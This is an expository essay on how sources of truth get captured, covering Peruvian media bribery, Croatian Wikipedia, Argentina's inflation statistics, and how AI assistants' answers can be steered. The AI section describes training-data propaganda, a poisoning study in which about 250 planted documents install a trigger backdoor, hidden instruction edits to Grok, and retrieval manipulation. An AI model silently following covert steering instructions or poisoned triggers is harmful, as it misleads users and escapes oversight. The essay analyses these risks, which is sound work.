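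Montesinos demanded written receipts for his bribes, made some recipients sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings. The tapes gave him a hold over everyone he paid. McMillan and Zoido used these records and other evidence to compile a list of bribe prices for 1998 to 2000.

| Recipients | Approximate cost per month |
|---|---|
| Television channels | More than $3 million |
| Politicians, for a majority in Congress | Less than $300,000 |
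| Judges | $250,000 (a rough estimate) |

The most popular channel, Channel 4, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news programmes before they went out. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline, $5,000 for a full-page article and $500 for a shorter one.

McMillan and Zoido attribute the difference in price partly to the number of people Montesinos had to buy. The president's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority, so Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides. He had many members to choose from, so none could demand much. But any popular channel he left out could have broadcast what the others suppressed, so each could hold out for a high price, as in Besley and Prat's model. Television owners were also richer than judges and politicians,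 which explains some of the difference.

The one channel Montesinos did not bribe was Channel N, a cable news service with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper whose print run of 80,000 he thought too small to worry about. At a press conference on 14 September 2000, opposition politicians played a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, activists showed the channel on large screens in the streets, and the bribed channels soon began to show the tape too. The government collapsed, and President Alberto Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

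The earliest dated television bribe in these records is from October 1998, so the arrangement lasted about two years. There had been signs of corruption before the tape. Ivcher's channel had reported on Montesinos's income in 1997, and independent newspapers had made their own accusations. Montesinos denied such charges and made counter-accusations, and the tabloids smeared the journalists, but he could not do the same with a film of himself handing over money.

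Besley and Prat's model fits these events fairly well, because one outlet that had not been bought was enough to end the media's silence. But Channel N could not inform the whole country alone, and it had broadcast critical journalism for some time without forcing anyone from power. The government was also already weak. Growth had slowed, and a blatantly rigged election that spring had led to street protests. McMillan and Zoido contrast this with Ukraine, where in 2000 an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power.

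### Croatian Wikipedia: capture by appointment

Wikipedia has no owner for a controller to bribe. Volunteers write it, and those on each language edition choose administrators, who can block other users. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. The Croatian article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist government ran during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

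Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out how this happened. The founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007. For a time, a member of the next generation was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user with the power to appoint administrators. The group gave positions to friends, made decisions in private chats and used fake accounts to rig elections. It also blocked critics, in one case by citing a rule against hate speech after an editor pointed out the site's far-right bias.

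The group also captured the means of detecting its abuses. On Wikipedia, "checkusers" can see technical data that help to show whether one person is running several accounts. One of the group's leaders got two allies appointed as checkusers, and according to an official who worked on such cases, one of them later fabricated data to make himself look innocent. The *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) examined the affair for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Wikipedia. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

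Nobody captured the Serbian edition, although it had a similar readership, about 4 million devices a month, and equally nationalist subject matter. One of its founders described giving administrator status to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat status to anyone who stayed for two, which meant that no clique could keep the posts for itself. One editor recalled that the community was split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also had written rules on what administrators could do and how to remove them. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that a project is most at risk when it is worth capturing, closed to new leaders and run on personal relationships instead of rules.

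This explanation comes mainly from comparing two editions, so other differences may have mattered. For example, the Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month and the Croatian edition 181, partly because more people speak Serbian.

Editors had complained about administrators since about 2007 and the press had covered the problem since 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Yet Wikipedia's editors did not ban the leading administrator from all its editions until November 2020. The foundation's report appeared the following June. Its author, an anonymous outside expert, called the failure of Wikipedia's complaints process a significant weakness and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

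Editors on Croatian Wikipedia could see the problem but could not remove the people responsible. Editors elsewhere had the power to remove them, but each Wikipedia edition largely governs itself. Readers may not have known about any of this, and nobody measured how many of them believed what they read.

### Argentina: a captured institute that people stopped believing

In early 2007 Argentina's government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute. Annual inflation had passed 10 percent, and the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 percent in January to 0.4 percent in February. INDEC's employees publicly exposed the capture almost at once.

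It took longer to show how wrong the figures were. In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) used software to record prices on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day between October 2007 and March 2011. Online prices rose at close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Chile, they rose by an average of 3.0 percent a year, compared with an official 3.2 percent, and in Venezuela by 27.4 percent, compared with 29.4 percent. In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.1 percent a year, while the official rate was 8.4 percent.

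Cavallo tried a different supermarket, then only goods under price controls, and then a basic basket of 45 foods, but the gap remained each time. He could best reproduce the official index by taking one third of the online rate. This suggests that officials left the thousands of underlying prices alone and changed only the final figure, which only a handful of people would see before publication. The false figure also distorted statistics that depended on it. In early 2011 the official poverty rate was 9.9 percent, but Cavallo's prices implied 25.9 percent.

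Others found signs of manipulation in the published figures alone. In many collections of numbers, about 30 percent begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Tampering with inflation data* checks for this pattern in Argentina's official inflation figures for 2006 to 2015, independent figures for the same years, earlier Argentine figures and figures from other countries. Only the official figures for 2006 to 2015 departed from the pattern enough to suggest manipulation, although rounding is another possible explanation.

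In 2011 Argentina's government tried to silence its critics by fining private economists 500,000 pesos each, and after a judge rejected the fines it threatened to prosecute them. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, but the manipulation lasted almost nine years, until a new government took office in December 2015.

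The false figures didn't persuade most people. Cavallo and colleagues found that household expectations soon moved away from the official rate and followed the unofficial estimates, which were about 10 percentage points higher. In a December 2012 experiment, they gave most of their 3,138 respondents a real statistic showing inflation of about 10, 20 or 30 percent, and told them whether it came from an official or an unofficial source. People responded to an official figure of 10 percent much as they did to an unofficial figure of 20 percent, apparently adding back the ten points they thought the government had removed.

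Cavallo and colleagues describe this as rational learning:

new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial figure + w₂ × (official figure − suspected bias)

People who know the size of a source's bias can still learn from it, unlike the trusting listeners in the averaging models. Suppose someone expects inflation of 22 percent, sees an unofficial figure of 24 and an official figure of 10, and gives all three equal weight. If they take the official figure at face value, they will believe inflation is 18.7 percent. If they suspect the official figure is 10 points too low, they will treat it as 20 and arrive at 22 percent.

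Argentines were unusually well placed to do this. They saw prices whenever they went shopping, inflation was constantly in the news, and several rival estimates were available. Participants in the experiment were also richer, better educated and less likely to have voted for the president than average, although adjusting for such differences gave similar results.

The government controlled INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, but did not fully capture it, because the public stopped trusting its figures. Control also hurt the government, as investors demanded much higher interest on new government debt. Survey respondents reacted nearly twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, and Cavallo and colleagues think the manipulation may be the reason.

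INDEC's independence is in dispute again. The Buenos Aires Times reported in February 2026 that the agency's head had resigned and that, within hours, the government had shelved a new method of measuring inflation. The government denied interfering. In September it ruled out updating the method because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026) reports that the cabinet chief defended the current index as robust and up to international standards.

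El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports a private estimate that inflation since December 2023 would be 344.3 percent under the shelved method, 15.5 points more than under the current one. The price level would be only about 3.6 percent higher. A government can prefer an old method for political reasons without falsifying anything, and outsiders knew enough about both methods to estimate the difference.

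### The case that every source can be captured

These cases lend some support to the sweeping claim that no source of truth is safe. People run every source, and their interests, fears and friends can influence them. Some can't be bought, as Ivcher's refusal suggests, but a controller can replace them. The government was able to take over Bevacqua's index without needing her cooperation.

Appointing someone to oversee a trusted source doesn't solve the problem, because the overseer can be captured too. On Croatian Wikipedia, a group that used fake accounts took over the checkusers, the editors responsible for detecting such accounts. In Peru, Montesinos bribed judges on the National Elections Board, which was supposed to enforce the rules on candidates. Regulators and fact-checkers have the same weakness.

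Trust also makes a source more worth capturing, because whoever captures the most trusted source gains the most influence. Kharazian and colleagues found a similar pattern with readership on Wikipedia, where the Croatian and Serbian editions were attractive targets because many people read them, and the smaller Serbo-Croatian edition was not. If a society found a perfectly reliable source and relied on it for everything, that source would be an extremely valuable target.

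Karl Popper's lecture "On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance" (1960) gave a more general reason to doubt that any source is safe. Philosophers had long argued about whether knowledge comes from the senses or from reason. Popper thought both sides had replaced the authority of the church or of Aristotle with another authority. In his view no source is authoritative, because every source sometimes leads people into error. Tracing a claim back to its origin doesn't settle whether it is true either. Someone who doubts a newspaper report can ask the reporter how they knew, and then ask the reporter's informant the same thing, but each answer raises another question.

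Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who distrust their own judgement usually trust that of "the world", which for most of them means their own party, church or social class. He thought it rarely troubled them that other groups were just as confident of the opposite, or that the accident of birth had decided which group they trusted.

### Capture has a price and can be discovered

A controller who could capture any single source may still be unable to capture them all. One who can afford only three of Besley and Prat's five outlets gains nothing by buying them if the other two publish. A more trusted outlet is more valuable to capture, but it can also cost more to buy, because an outlet with a large audience earns more by publishing and its owners have a reputation to lose. McMillan and Zoido suggest that this may be why Montesinos never bought *El Comercio*, which one family had controlled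 since 1898.

Every accomplice might expose the scheme. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people. If each had a one in a thousand chance of exposing him in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would expose him was 20 percent over one year and 4 percent over two. In reality the chances were not independent, since his tapes gave everyone a reason to keep quiet. Still, the risk of exposure generally grows with the number of accomplices, which may be why a controller would prefer altering one final figure in an office to bribing a whole country's press.

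Researchers can study only the captures that somebody noticed, so nobody knows how many remain hidden. Among the known cases, exposure ended a capture only when someone able to remove the controllers acted on it. In Croatia and Argentina, people knew about the problem early, but control still lasted about nine years in both countries.

### Claims that anyone can test again

Popper concluded that we should replace the question of which sources are best with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" He compared the first question to asking who should rule, because the answer to both would be an authority. His answer to the second was to criticise and test the claim itself, wherever it came from.

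Mill's defence of free discussion rests on the same idea. He thought fallible people should still act on their beliefs, but he distinguished between treating an opinion as true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity, and treating it as true to prevent anyone from refuting it. The beliefs we have most reason to hold, he wrote, rest only on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

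Such an invitation proved valuable in Argentina. The public did not have to trust Cavallo more than INDEC, because he described a method that others could repeat and showed that it matched the official figures in four countries where nobody had raised the same alarm. The government could dismiss INDEC's statisticians and threaten economists in Buenos Aires, but it could not stop a computer abroad from collecting prices from supermarket websites.

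A controller who captures an authority controls every claim that people accept on its word. But if anyone can retest a claim, the controller has to stop or discredit every tester the public might hear, and one tester who reports honestly can be enough to reopen the question. Scientific replication offers this protection when other laboratories can afford to repeat the experiment.

In mathematics, no one has to take an author's word for the reasoning in a machine-checked proof, because a program verifies every step by fixed rules. Anyone can run the program again, or write a different one to check the same proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says it means.

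Measurements are less secure than proofs, because some can be made only once. If nobody had recorded Argentina's prices in 2008, no later researcher could have collected them. Historical events leave only documents and memories, which a controller may destroy or bury under forgeries, and outsiders can't test a government's account of secret intelligence. Mill accepted that persecution can suppress a truth for centuries, but he thought truth's advantage was that people in a later age would generally rediscover it. This is more plausible for a law of nature than for a fact such as who gave an order.

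Most citizens will never repeat a measurement or run a proof checker, so they still have to trust people who do. Re-testing spreads that trust over many people, each of whom can show when the others are wrong.

### Capturable sources are not all equally untrustworthy

Even if no source is immune to capture, some are still far more informative than others. Suppose a government wants people to believe that inflation is low. An independent statistics office is right 95 percent of the time, while a captured one always reports low inflation. If there is a 1 percent chance that the office is captured, a report of low inflation should raise the confidence of someone who thought low and high inflation equally likely from 50 to 94 percent that inflation is low. If the chance of capture is 50 percent, the same report should raise their confidence only to 65 percent.

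If the same office reports high inflation, the person should be 95 percent confident that inflation is high, however likely they thought capture was beforehand, because a captured office would never report that. Someone who rejects all official statistics as propaganda ignores this information.

Popper warned against the opposite mistake, which he called the conspiracy theory of ignorance. People who think the truth is obvious have to explain why others fail to see it, and they tend to conclude that someone wicked is hiding it. But honest people often get things wrong, so a mistaken source is not necessarily captured.

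No source is immune to capture if people must take its word. With enough money, legal power or patience, someone could capture any newspaper, encyclopedia, court or statistics office, so a society takes a serious risk when it depends on one of them alone. The cases do not show that one actor can easily capture every source at once, that the public will go on believing a captured source, or that all sources deserve equal suspicion. A claim is hardest to control when many people can test it without the controller's permission and can make the results known.

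## What do AI assistants change about who controls information?

People now ask AI assistants questions they once took to a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a government office, and the company behind an assistant can change its answers for every user at once. How much control this gives depends on how many people rely on the same few assistants for disputed facts, and on who can alter the answers unnoticed.

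### How many people use them, and for what

In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

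ChatGPT dominates the use of AI assistants in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. About half used AI assistants and 44 percent used ChatGPT, so roughly nine in ten assistant users used ChatGPT. About a quarter of adults used Gemini, and one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. Six in ten read the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. These summaries reach people who never chose to consult an assistant.

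Much of this use has nothing to do with disputed facts. In the Pew survey, about four in ten adults used an assistant to search for information, but only 13 percent got news from one. Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend on what the survey asks. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 21 percent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicted that 15 percent of voters would seek information from AI assistants. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI, which could include a polling station's opening hours.

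In the voting model, when everyone else was right 60 percent of the time, one in six voters sharing a false answer was enough to mislead the majority. If 21 percent of voters took the same false answer from AI, they would exceed that threshold. But these voters don't all use the same assistant, and most of them presumably also follow the news or talk to friends. They may have less to check an answer against in small contests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests and sent Claude a photograph of her ballot.

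### How an assistant produces an answer

Someone could steer an AI assistant's answers at any stage, from training the model to displaying its response. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. When someone asks a question, software combines it with standing instructions from the company, and often with web pages that a search tool has just retrieved. The model writes its answer from all of this, and the product's design determines whether the user sees links, a warning or a refusal.

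| What shapes the answer | Who can change it | What a change costs | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes text in bulk | Little for a state that already runs its own media | Very low, since few developers publish their data |
| Later training | The developer, sometimes under a government's rules | Thousands of examples and some computing time | Outsiders can measure the effect but rarely prove the cause |
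| Standing instructions | A few employees | Minutes of work | None, unless the company publishes them or they leak |
| Retrieved pages | The developer, and anyone with a website | One person's time and some AI tools | Fairly high, if the answer links to its sources |
| Product design | The developer | Engineering time | Mixed: users see a refusal, but not how the product ranks sources |

### Training data

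Governments that control their own media can influence AI assistants without contacting an AI company. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public collections of Chinese-language training data. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from the propaganda, which suggests that their training data included it. When the researchers gave an open model extra training on the propaganda, the model described China's leaders and institutions more favourably.

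Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. An auditor who tested them only in English would miss this difference. The experiment with the open model shows that propaganda can cause such a difference, but not how much of it propaganda explains in commercial models.

China's government paid for these articles to influence human readers, so their effect on AI assistants cost it nothing extra. An actor without a national press would have to plant text deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), only about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Changing what a model says about a well-documented subject probably takes far more,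 because the training data already contains many other documents about it.

### Later training

Later training gives a developer more precise control, since it can choose the subject and write the answers it wants. China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 required AI companies to test which questions their models refused. Each company had to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A company therefore could not pass by having its model avoid politics.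 It had to train the model to give acceptable answers, which users find harder to recognise as censorship than refusals.

Retraining can also remove such restrictions if the developer lets others download the model. The American company Perplexity did this with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and described the work in *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025). Perplexity listed about 300 topics that China censors and retrained the model using about 40,000 questions on those topics. But most people use whatever version a company offers them, and only the developer can retrain a model that others can't download.

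### Standing instructions

A company can change an assistant's standing instructions without retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, xAI's assistant, Grok, began replying to posts on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white farmers are being systematically exterminated. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

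Montesinos had to deal with more than 1,600 people in Peru, but at xAI one person with the right access could change the answers on a whole platform overnight. Users noticed within hours, but only because the change was clumsy and Grok's answers brought up South Africa even when people had asked about something else. An instruction that affected only answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

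Users had discovered a less noticeable change that February, when Grok displayed instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. If Grok had hidden its instructions, users would have seen only an answer with some sources missing.

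Publishing an assistant's instructions makes this kind of steering easier to detect. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace a slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to a single line in its instructions because xAI had published them for that feature. Outsiders still have to trust that the published version is complete and in use. The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed that steering an assistant towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be consumer fraud.

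### Retrieved pages

People outside an AI company can influence its assistant's answers by writing the pages that the assistant retrieves. Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior posts at Google, Zoom and Rumble, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief. He wanted both people and AI assistants to read it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a test in which *The Washington Post* asked six companies' assistants for a guide to every race in the November election, using an address in each of the roughly 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent.

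The site wrongly credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about a political slant because Rumble is popular with the far right. The mistakes the *Post* listed don't favour either party, and Ezrick says he strives for accuracy and made several changes after seeing the newspaper's findings. Still, the case shows that one person could have slanted a large share of Copilot's answers.

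Ezrick succeeded partly because of a lack of competition. Faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, an established site with a staff of about 90, had blocked ChatGPT until the site corrected them in October. The founder of Smarter.Vote, another small AI-based site, thinks AI assistants favour the site because it cites its sources. Careful readers look for citations too, but anyone who wants to seem reliable can add them.

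Influence of this kind is cheap but easy to lose. After the *Post* showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell from 22 percent to 4 percent in a second round of tests. By contrast, Claude, which had first relied on established non-profit guides, cited the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round. Its developer, Anthropic, did not explain the change. Website owners compete for attention, but an assistant's developer decides how it searches and can exclude any site.

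Foreign governments can compete for attention in the same way. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four leading assistants cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times, in 35 percent of their answers on foreign policy. This figure overstates how often the assistants passed on propaganda, because an assistant can cite RT for what Russia's government claims without endorsing the claim.

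NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined whether AI assistants endorse false stories spread by foreign states. NPR, an American public broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The assistants mostly rejected the stories and did better than ordinary search results. AI search summaries did worse than ordinary results but still rejected most of the stories.

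These results are compatible with the Ballot Brief's success. When a falsehood is prominent enough for NewsGuard to track, journalists have often already published corrections that an assistant can find. Hardly anyone writes about a minor candidate for Congress, so one website can supply most of what an assistant retrieves. A captured encyclopedia in a small language can do the same. In States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI platforms answer American voters' questions, 12.3 percent of all links went to Wikipedia. If assistants had existed while the far-right group controlled Croatian Wikipedia, they might have repeated its account of Jasenovac to people who never opened the site.

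### Product design

Developers also decide which sources to build into an assistant and when it should refuse to answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding voting information from Democracy Works directly to ChatGPT. This was probably a good choice, because Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local election officials. But OpenAI made the choice for all its American users, and it could replace Democracy Works with another supplier just as easily.

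Some choices AI services make are visible only when someone compares thousands of answers, so voters could not notice them from their own conversations. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, 32 percent of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Until October, the services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. That month they cut back sharply on citing social media, and cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

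A newspaper edition carries the same articles for every reader, so readers can compare what they read and critics can quote it. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that assistants may answer the same question differently for different people. The researchers Hsu describes think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. But if answers do depend on the user, whoever controls an assistant could mislead only the people least likely to object, and an auditor with a test account might never see the false answers.

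### Errors that nobody intended

Assistants also mislead people when nobody is trying to steer them. Gardner's researchers took their questions from popular Google searches and covered 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Wrong or outdated facts appeared in one in three of Claude's voting answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

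McQue (2026) reported the companies' responses for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

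Nothing in these results suggests that the errors were planned. Error rates differed widely between companies, and outdated deadlines would be expected if the software had retrieved an old page. Schaul and Duncan found similar mistakes in the *Post*'s voter guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and 48 percent of the time the assistants failed to say which congressional district an address was in.

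Frequent accidental errors can, however, hide a few deliberate ones. Suppose an assistant gets 10 percent of its answers about voting wrong and someone secretly raises this to 11 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 15,000 answers from before the change and as many from after. Detection would be much easier if the tester knew which subject to examine, or if the new errors all favoured one party.

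Even when a model's answers clearly change, testers can't tell why from the answers alone. Fortune (2025) describes a study that repeatedly asked language models about the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, the models linked Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and linked Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers thought news events might have caused such shifts but could not be sure. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring, which would at least show when a change began. Testers could then check whether it coincided with a news event or a new version of the model.

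### A default source of facts

As assistants make fewer mistakes, people will have less reason to check them. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, thinks many people may come to treat assistants as a "truth oracle". He argues that assistants no longer rely on a language model alone, because they can search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data. Narayanan sees their remaining errors as engineering problems that developers are gradually solving. He expects "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to go to assistants, and estimates that the wider shift is about a decade away.

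He compares this to Wikipedia, which people distrusted at first and later treated as an authority. He says his young children may never experience AI's false statements the way adults do today. Some people on X already settle arguments by asking Grok, and he says most of them are conservatives with little trust in the established press.

Narayanan stresses that this outcome is not inevitable or necessarily good. His forecast is mainly about questions with settled answers, and he thinks journalists will still be needed for contested ones. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies shape their algorithms. He also wants a broad coalition that might support a tax on those companies.

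The public could also resist, though distrust has not stopped people from using AI assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten of the Americans who don't use AI assistants think they are unlikely to start within a year, and that about six in ten adults lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. But the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in a year, and adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effects even though younger adults use it most.

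Distrust protected Argentines from false inflation figures because they had other estimates to consult. Assistants could weaken the sources of such alternatives. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites evidence that visits to trusted news sites have fallen as the use of assistants has grown, although other changes may also have contributed. Assistants depend on those sites too. In Gardner's study, local and regional news outlets supplied 17 percent of all citations and national outlets another 10.8 percent.

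Narayanan calls the imbalance of power between AI companies and publishers the "real crisis". Publishers need assistants to bring them readers, but an AI company can do without any single publisher, so it can pay less for journalism than the work is worth. If newspapers close as a result, voters will have fewer independent reports to check an assistant's answers against, and the assistant will have fewer to draw on.

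## How much can control of the media change what people believe?

Whoever controls a newspaper, a television channel or an AI assistant decides what it publishes, but the audience may not believe it, as Argentina's government found with its inflation figures. Because researchers can't expose half a country to propaganda and shield the other half, they look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who receives a broadcast. For radio and television, that is often geography. A hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal for reasons that have nothing to do with the villagers' politics.

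### Germany and Russia

The German state controlled radio before and after the Nazis took power, so the same transmitters carried opposite messages within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared election results in places with stronger and weaker signals. From 1929 the Weimar governments broadcast pro-government political news and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations switched to Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, about five weeks of this propaganda had reversed the pattern and undone the effect of more than three years of Weimar broadcasts.

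Later broadcasts helped the Nazis recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, as shown by evidence such as medieval pogroms. In places with little such history, the broadcasts made people less likely to act against Jews.

Transmitters usually stood near large cities, so places with good reception differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The March 1933 election was also far from free. The Nazi vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent, but by then the government had suspended civil liberties and was arresting Communists. If intimidation was worse in places with good reception, some of its effect would look like the effect of radio.

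The Russian study covers a more ordinary election, held in 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas that had the signal with similar areas that did not. Access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The government's party won only about 23 percent of the national vote, so 8.9 points was a very large effect. In a survey of individual voters, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than people who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier but did not watch.

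NTV was independent of the government, but its owner backed a rival political bloc. The study therefore measures the effect of one slanted channel competing with others slanted the opposite way, and it can't show whether viewers ended up better informed. The government's party was also only a few months old, so voters had few settled opinions about it, and an older party might have lost fewer votes. Even so, the result helps to explain why a government would go to such lengths to silence one popular channel. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV.

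### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. A popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. An international tribunal later convicted its founders, and many writers have treated RTLM as the leading example of media causing mass violence.

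*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much violence the radio station RTLM caused during the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some places, so the study calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM and compared this with the number of people prosecuted there for crimes during the genocide. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participation. Coverage by a station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not only radio reception.

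He attributed the involvement of about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Among members of organised militias, the share was 22,000 of 77,000, or about 29 percent. He attributed the involvement of 16,000 of those 22,000 to RTLM reception in neighbouring villages rather than their own. He argues that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others in person.

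In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus doubted that radio had such a large role, based on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of those who answered the question, about 85 percent said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. The timing also doesn't fit a simple story of incitement, because the most extreme broadcasts in the surviving transcripts date mostly from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

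Killers have reasons to lie about their motives, and blaming the authorities may have seemed safer than admitting to hatred. The survey is also partly compatible with the estimate. A man whose neighbour listened to RTLM and then recruited him could truthfully say that radio had not led him to take part, but Yanagizawa-Drott's method would still count his participation as an effect of the station.

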